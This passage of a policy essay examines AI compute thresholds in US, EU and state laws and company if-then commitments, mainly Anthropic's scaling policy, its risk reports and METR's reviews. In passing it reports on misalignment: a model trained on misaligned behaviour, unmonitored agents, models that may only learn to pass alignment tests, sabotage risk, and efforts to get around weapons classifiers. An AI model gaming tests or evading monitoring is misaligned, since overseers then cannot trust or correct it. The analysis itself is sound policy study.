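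They conclude from this that governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it whichever forecast turns out to be right. Examples include stronger software defences and systems for reporting incidents. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations, since that creates single points of failure.

Adoption in 2026 gives them some support. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees use AI daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

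Even in programming, where people use AI heavily, much of the gain doesn't reach users. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Amodei had conceded to Patel that having AI write 90% of the lines of code is a weak test of productivity. He expects companies to adopt AI much faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly, because they still have to check security, get legal approval and change how people work.

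Spending on AI has grown much faster than one might expect from these surveys. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A modest number of heavy users can produce that much revenue while most firms change little, so this growth does not show that AI has spread through the economy.

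If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI may reach a capability threshold years before it has any wider economic effect, so a rule meant to help displaced workers, for instance, should depend on employment or on how firms use AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, a claim that no test of software tasks can establish. Another advantage of resilience is that much of it needs no trigger, because better software security, for example, is worth having now.

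The argument is weaker for harms that do not depend on widespread adoption. A hacker needs only one capable model and does not need an organization's approval to use it. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model exists, and METR's findings at Anthropic concern this use. In these cases, slow adoption elsewhere provides little extra time to respond, and a rule triggered by evidence of widespread use would take effect too late. Slow adoption may even increase the danger if attackers start using new models before the hospitals and utilities they target have used the same models to fix their software.

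## Compute thresholds in use

An AI model's capability is hard to forecast and slow to measure, but before a training run starts, the company knows roughly how much compute it will take. Lawmakers have therefore tied most rules for the largest models to training compute. The usual thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, both date from 2023, when no model had reached 10²⁶.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

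Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter, a cheap measurement to identify models that merit closer scrutiny. More compute reliably lowers a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them.

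Compute is also easy to calculate. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so a thousand of them would take about a year to reach 10²⁵. A developer can do this calculation before training, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold usually gets a weaker model.

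Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they are harder to run and need a finished model. They propose that a developer who crosses the compute threshold must notify the regulator and test the model, and that the test results determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could also require precautions at the threshold, provided it drops them if they prove unnecessary.

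Compute is attractive as a threshold because outsiders could check it, but so far nobody does. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on companies' self-reported figures.

### What the laws require

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first national threshold, at 10²⁶ operations. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about current and planned training, explain how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

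President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that the largest model released in 2024 was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The general threshold therefore disappeared before any released model had reached it, although the duty to report planned training may have produced some reports.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
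|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security and red-team results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify, test, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report on each model and, for larger companies, a risk framework | In force since January 2026 |
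| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largest developers only | Similar to California's, plus outside audits | Passed in 2026 |

The EU's duties go furthest, because a provider must reduce the risks it finds as well as describe them. Providers can contest the classification, but they must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act allows this only "exceptionally". The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026, a year after the duties began.

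California's SB 53 sets two tiers of requirements for AI developers. A developer that passes only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for the framework. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

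New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California's usually gives them 15 days. The Illinois bill passed the state's House unanimously, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires outside auditors to check that companies follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a proposed federal law would override all three.

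### More models above the line

Four models had exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on it. A year later, 24 had. The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
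| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They began with the total computing power the world would use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute. The largest single run could take 5% to 50% of a year's total, so they ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values.

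The method's 90% ranges contained all the actual counts for 2020–2023, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the model was built with data from those years. Epoch AI's count in April 2025 is a better check. It found about 30 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that rate, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast but within the range.

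The forecast also included the first couple of models passing 10²⁷ in 2026. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, published by EconoTimes in December 2026, puts leading models at roughly that level.

These totals differ from the number of models that any one law covers. Some developers never offer their models in Europe, and some models may not count as general-purpose. A company that modifies somebody else's model may also acquire duties of its own. The totals include every older model, but a regulator's workload depends more on new releases, which rise in the median forecast from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. That increase would mean a lot of extra work for a small office, though it is far slower than the growth of compute.

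Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A regulator could, for example, reset the threshold every three months to one tenth of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models would exceed it each year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% ranges run from six to 35.

A moving threshold would keep the workload manageable, but it makes sense only if a model becomes less worrying once somebody trains a bigger one. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a model that sets the record today will drop below the threshold in about 20 months, even though it will be just as useful to a bioterrorist as before. One company's enormous training run could also suddenly free its smaller rivals from their duties.

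### Capable models below the line

Hardware growth pushes more models over a fixed threshold, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months.

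The EU's threshold would have covered GPT-4 but not a better model released within two years of it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later by the Chinese company DeepSeek, outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. Its published size and training data imply that its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth as many.

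Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run. They thought measuring fine-tuning compute was impractical because it typically added about 1% to the main run's compute and developers often repeat fine-tuning. But they also cited estimates that improvements after the main run can raise capability as much as five to 20 times more training compute would. Since then, companies have moved far more compute into reinforcement learning, so California's rule, which counts this compute as well as the main run, now works better on this point. A model that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the main run and the same number in reinforcement learning would exceed a 10²⁶ threshold under California's rule but not under Heim and Koessler's.

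None of these laws counts inference, the computation a model performs each time somebody uses it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability that normally requires 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The user has to pay for the extra inference every time, so leaving inference out of the laws matters most for rare, valuable tasks, such as finding one serious software flaw.

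Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. The EU's count includes compute used to generate training data, but a developer who distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute went into that model.

### Too low and too high at once

The two trends have opposite effects. The table assumes that a law sets its threshold at the size of the largest training run at the time, that the largest run then grows fourfold a year (the long-run rate Heim and Koessler give), and that algorithms improve at Ho's central rate.

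| Years since the law | Threshold as a share of the largest run | Compute needed for the original capability, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 35% |
| 2 | 6% | 13% |
| 3 | 2% | 4% |

After three years, the law covers models trained with as little as a sixty-fourth of the compute used for the largest one. Yet a developer can now build a model with the capabilities that worried the drafters using about 4% of the compute that would bring it under the law. Actual growth has been slower, but the pattern is the same. Compute for the largest training run rose from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to roughly 10²⁷ in 2026, a 20-fold increase instead of 64-fold.

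Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on the danger. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because that ability stays dangerous even as it takes less compute to reach. If the danger comes from attackers having better tools than defenders, it may be right to raise the threshold, since last year's hacking tools do less damage once companies have fixed the flaws they exploit. Heim and Koessler list further reasons to raise it: experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper computing brings in smaller developers, who find the rules more burdensome.

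No single compute threshold can track both kinds of danger. The old export limits on computers, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), only ever had to go up, so officials at least knew which direction to move them.

### Changing the number

LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's expert working group that any threshold will become obsolete, so the law should make it quick and easy to update. The EU's AI Act allows this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission could also introduce further thresholds alongside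 the first.

The Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for a change, although better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and better hardware is usually a reason to raise it. The Commission says it aims to keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues have recommended 10²⁶ with regular reviews. But in September 2026, nearly three years after negotiators agreed on the threshold, Ansari still listed it as 10²⁵.

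The Commission can also place individual models in the systemic-risk class based on criteria such as their number of users or access to tools. This lets it cover efficient models that stay below the compute threshold. However, somebody has to notice such a model first, and its developer has no duty to announce it in advance.

California's procedure is slower. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act*. Changing the threshold requires an amendment passed by the legislature and signed by the governor, and the legislature does not have to act on the department's recommendations.

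A draft of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, also covered any model expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, as *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains. This would have accounted for better algorithms automatically, but somebody would have had to judge which newer models were equivalent. Heim and Koessler consider such measures much harder to apply than a simple count of operations. Proposed amendments described by the California State Assembly would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties and has a weaker process for updating the threshold.

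### Who should fall under a 10²⁵ threshold?

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers became public in October 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and includes a $500 million revenue test, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected at once. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November, according to EconoTimes, he argued that better-funded companies could absorb the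 costs more easily, which might favour them over smaller rivals.

Sacks is right that 10²⁵ operations no longer marks the frontier, since it is about 1% of the compute behind the leading models. The usual reply is that compute thresholds spare small developers, because training costs rise in proportion to compute. A rough estimate of those costs helps test this. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁵ operations take about seven million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million and one of 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion.

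A hobbyist or a university department could not afford $14 million, but a well-funded start-up could. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $3.5 million in four years. Sacks exaggerated when he said "most of Silicon Valley", because most technology companies use or adapt existing models rather than train large ones from scratch. But he said "eventually", and a fixed threshold does reach smaller companies every year.

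The revenue test answers much of this objection. By Rijo's account, the draft would require the biggest laboratories to pay for outside evaluations every 180 days. If the lower tier resembled California's, a start-up above 10²⁵ would mainly have to publish a short report. The objection is stronger against the EU's threshold, because the Act has no revenue test. A start-up that crosses that threshold must test its model, reduce the risks and secure its systems, just as the largest companies must.

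Under a revenue test, a laboratory with billions in investment but nothing yet on sale could train one of the most powerful models in the world and still fall into the lighter tier.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate companies instead of individual models. Rules would apply once a company's annual spending on AI research, or its total use of compute, passed a set amount. This would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no revenue, and companies could not avoid the rules by spreading their work over several smaller models. But the threshold would be a fixed number in a fast-growing industry, so it would need updating too. LawAI prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures.

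A low threshold can be reasonable if its false alarms take little work to handle. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is easy to defend if it requires only a notice to the regulator and a basic set of tests, but it would be much harder to defend if each of the 165 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast needed an outside evaluation twice a year.

### Reporting or protection?

Most of these rules require a company to report when it crosses the threshold. The 2023 order required companies to tell the government what they were doing, but not to hold back a model that failed its tests. California requires a company to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, but a company could comply with a weak plan. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as a deliberate first step, meant to build evidence for later regulation. That fits Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter, but no American law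 has added the second stage of their plan, in which test results decide which safeguards a model needs.

Reporting can still help a government that has the power to act do so sooner, because it will already know who is training large models and how they test them.

California's law does offer one protection, which is that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. This makes a formerly voluntary promise enforceable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry a company of that size more than the fine.

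The EU's threshold comes closest to triggering protective measures. Providers must reduce systemic risks and secure their models, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. But the Act does not specify which safeguards a given capability requires, so providers largely decide that themselves, with guidance from a voluntary code of practice.

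In both Europe and the United States, compute thresholds in the law determine which companies need a safety plan, but the companies write most of the plan themselves. Even the auditors in Illinois will check a company against its own policies. The protection these thresholds provide therefore depends on what companies have promised to do when a model becomes dangerous, and on whether they do it.

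## Company if-then commitments in use

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework in which an AI company promised specific safeguards once its models reached specific capabilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's policy, which has the longest record, helped the company prepare one important set of safeguards in time. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

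### Agreeing before the danger arrives

People disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous, and they could still be arguing about forecasts when it is. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, thought they could let people agree on safeguards despite this disagreement. Suppose one person expects that within two years AI will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another thinks it never will. Both can promise that certain safeguards will be in place if a model has this ability. The sceptic expects the promise to require very little, and neither has to act on the other's forecast.

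Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name adapted from laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could help people make weapons. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and deployment.

Anthropic (2026) says the company hoped its if-then commitments would make staff finish safeguards faster, since they could not launch a model without them, and would lead competitors to copy the policy. It also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. It thought some of the later safeguards would probably be too difficult for one company, but hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

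This plan still needed a forecast. Safeguards take time to build, so a company must either start on them before its tests detect the danger or pause once they do. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. If it misjudged how fast its models would improve, it would therefore lose time and money, but it would not expose the public to an unprotected model.

### The biological-weapons threshold

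By 2025, one of Anthropic's ASL-3 thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out this ability, though it did not conclude that the model had it. In one trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, the day it released the model.

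The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. According to Karnofsky, besides building the classifiers, staff had to run them cheaply on every relevant product, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get the other companies that sell access to Claude to apply the same rules. These additional tasks fell to departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate.

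For security, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weights are large files, so the limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At ten megabytes a second, for example, an intruder would need more than a day to copy one terabyte.

Twenty months passed between the first policy and these safeguards, but almost none of that time came after the trigger, because Anthropic had done the work in advance. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the RSP. He is not a neutral judge, since he was responsible for much of the policy, but his account explains how a rule can shorten a lead time. He is less sure that protecting against this kind of misuse deserved so much effort.

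The security half went less well. About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard ever covered such insiders, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Even so, Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it took effect, which is a risk with any rule a company can change alone.

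The classifiers also had an eleven-month gap that the company had failed to notice, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. The safeguards had been in force for about 15 months by then, so the gap had existed for most of that time. A company can use a threshold to decide when to switch on a safeguard, but somebody still has to check that the safeguard works.

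OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both contain a similar threshold for biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", with an alert threshold below each one so that the company has warning before a model reaches that level.

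| Company | First model to get extra precautions over biological weapons | Date | The company's reading of its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | No definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Had reached the alert threshold |

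All three companies took precautions within about ten weeks of one another, though none had shown that its model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. They could act on a suspicion because the safeguards were ready and fairly cheap. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. OpenAI's commitment depends partly on its competitors, because its framework lets it relax its requirements if one of them releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

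### When the tests cannot settle it

Anthropic had expected that it would be fairly clear when a model crossed a threshold, but it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick, easy-to-run biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either, because a model can pass a written test and still be of little use to someone who has never grown a virus.

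Laboratory experiments should give a better answer, but they take months. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site had 153 novices attempt the main steps for producing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the others, but the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could not rule out that AI helps a little. It also did not test people with some training.

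Active Site published its results in February 2026, when Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked convincing evidence that the risk from Opus 4 had been high. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, or twice in nine months. They are only a rough guide to progress in biology, but even a clear result from a nine-month study would describe a model that was no longer the main concern.

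Anthropic could act while the evidence was ambiguous because it required safeguards as soon as it could not show that the risk was low, whereas governments and competitors wanted evidence that the risk was high. The threshold therefore triggered Anthropic's own safeguards but did little to persuade anyone else. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one threshold to do both.

The capability that matters most for the speed of AI progress is even harder to define. Until February 2026, Anthropic had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It then replaced both with a single threshold for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August,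 lists another update to this threshold and one to the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Each change may have had good technical reasons, but frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has reached the level that originally worried the company.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The later safety levels were a bigger problem. In 2023 Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at those levels would need. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, but dropped that promise in a later version of the policy. Nine months after activating ASL-3, it still had not worked out most of the ASL-4 safeguards.

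Staff generally understood that these would include protecting the weights from hackers working for governments. The research organisation RAND has described what it would take to stop the most capable of these hackers, and Anthropic quotes RAND's conclusion that this is "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve such protection in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Yet the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years.

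This gave Anthropic a strong incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, although a trigger should make an organisation look harder for danger. Such a finding could have required the company to stop work while its competitors continued, and it did not expect governments to respond. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to judge that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

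Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had replaced a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now lists stronger security against governments as a recommendation for the industry, and it no longer includes the promise to pause.

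The old promise had always had an exception. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have kept the promise and used the exception.

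Anthropic changed the default in its policy in 2026. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and had to justify weakening them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The evidence is usually unclear, and in those cases the default tends to determine what happens.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying the release anyway would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. Anthropic could have made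 commitments that didn't depend on its competitors, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a requirement that its board approve the release of very capable models.

Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little to the risk. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to admit what it will not do, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They think whether the change turns out well depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors react.

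### What the new policy has produced

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a published list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Karnofsky expected that difficult but achievable goals would motivate staff better than safeguards nobody knew how to build.

There is some early evidence that a company will do safety work without a threat to stop training. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company was only moderately confident of reaching the goal by January 2027, and that it finished in October 2026. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

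The Risk Reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. They have also disclosed embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several from the August report, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and a case of AI agents with access to sensitive resources that nobody was monitoring.

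METR's reviews assess how well the reports support their conclusions. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) expected them to appear in the public version. The reviewers could challenge the reasoning as well as the result, so the review achieved more than a test score or a threshold could have.

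In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

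The review had its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

A year earlier, METR (2025) had also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. This argument weakens as models improve, and with a doubling time of a few months, a favourable review may not stay valid for long. Better methods are not yet available. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them.

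### A threshold crossed on paper

The AI research threshold was the first real test of the new policy. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the company's figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

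With so much uncertainty, the difference between a speed-up of 1.97 and one of 2 is meaningless, but it can determine whether a company says it has crossed a threshold. METR thought that reporting a speed-up of roughly two would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

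METR published that outside review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, the last date the August report covered. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI advanced by about one doubling in that period. Anthropic said it kept most of the key evidence in METR's separate assessment private to avoid speeding up other developers.

On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it decided this "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done.

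Anthropic had therefore gone back to acting on a forecast, which if-then commitments were supposed to make unnecessary. This was probably the right choice, because waiting for proof from a finished model would have used up more of the lead time, and the company no longer had to stop work if it declared the threshold met. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its risks once honesty had milder consequences, and the declaration fits that prediction. But a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such risks, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the declaration.

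But the declaration also required less. Under version 3.0, reaching the research threshold committed Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap. The policy only recommended that the industry as a whole make a strong argument that the risk was acceptable.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could catch up. The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier and was not bound to do this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay about slowing the whole industry. In September, Cotra had noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their training after a series of misalignment incidents.

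These decisions suggest that companies will sometimes slow down on their own, though they may be responding to incidents and their leaders' judgement rather than a threshold. A pause in general release is narrower than the old promise, which also covered training. It does little to reduce the danger behind the research threshold, because the company can still use the model to speed up its own research.

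The thresholds also did not cover cyber operations. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 no longer mentioned them, though earlier versions had listed them for further study. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking, although the company's written policy did not require this.

### Usable practice or diverted effort?

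After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Karnofsky argued about its legacy with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Habryka thinks if-then commitments were a costly distraction. In about 2023, when people worried about AI were deciding what to ask governments for, he and others wanted to tell governments that AI was already advancing too fast and press for laws that would slow it directly, such as limits on training compute. He roughly estimates that 60% of the field's people and money went instead to plans that relied on capability tests and company commitments.

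Habryka thinks this approach has achieved little. No American law requires a particular safeguard when a model reaches a particular capability, and he doubts that anyone has worked out how to build capability tests into legislation. He argues that more direct measures, such as liability for harm caused by AI and a halt to building data centres, have attracted at least some political support. He would judge a policy by how much it slows AI progress now and how much easier it makes slowing progress later.

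Karnofsky replied that the political will to slow AI down had been weak in every form, which was an even bigger disappointment for people who wanted an immediate pause. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have been worse than one triggered later by dangerous capabilities, because it would have reduced the risk very little and kept researchers from learning from better models. Meanwhile, companies had begun testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match. Legislators find it much easier to require something companies already do. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require or expect companies to have safety frameworks.

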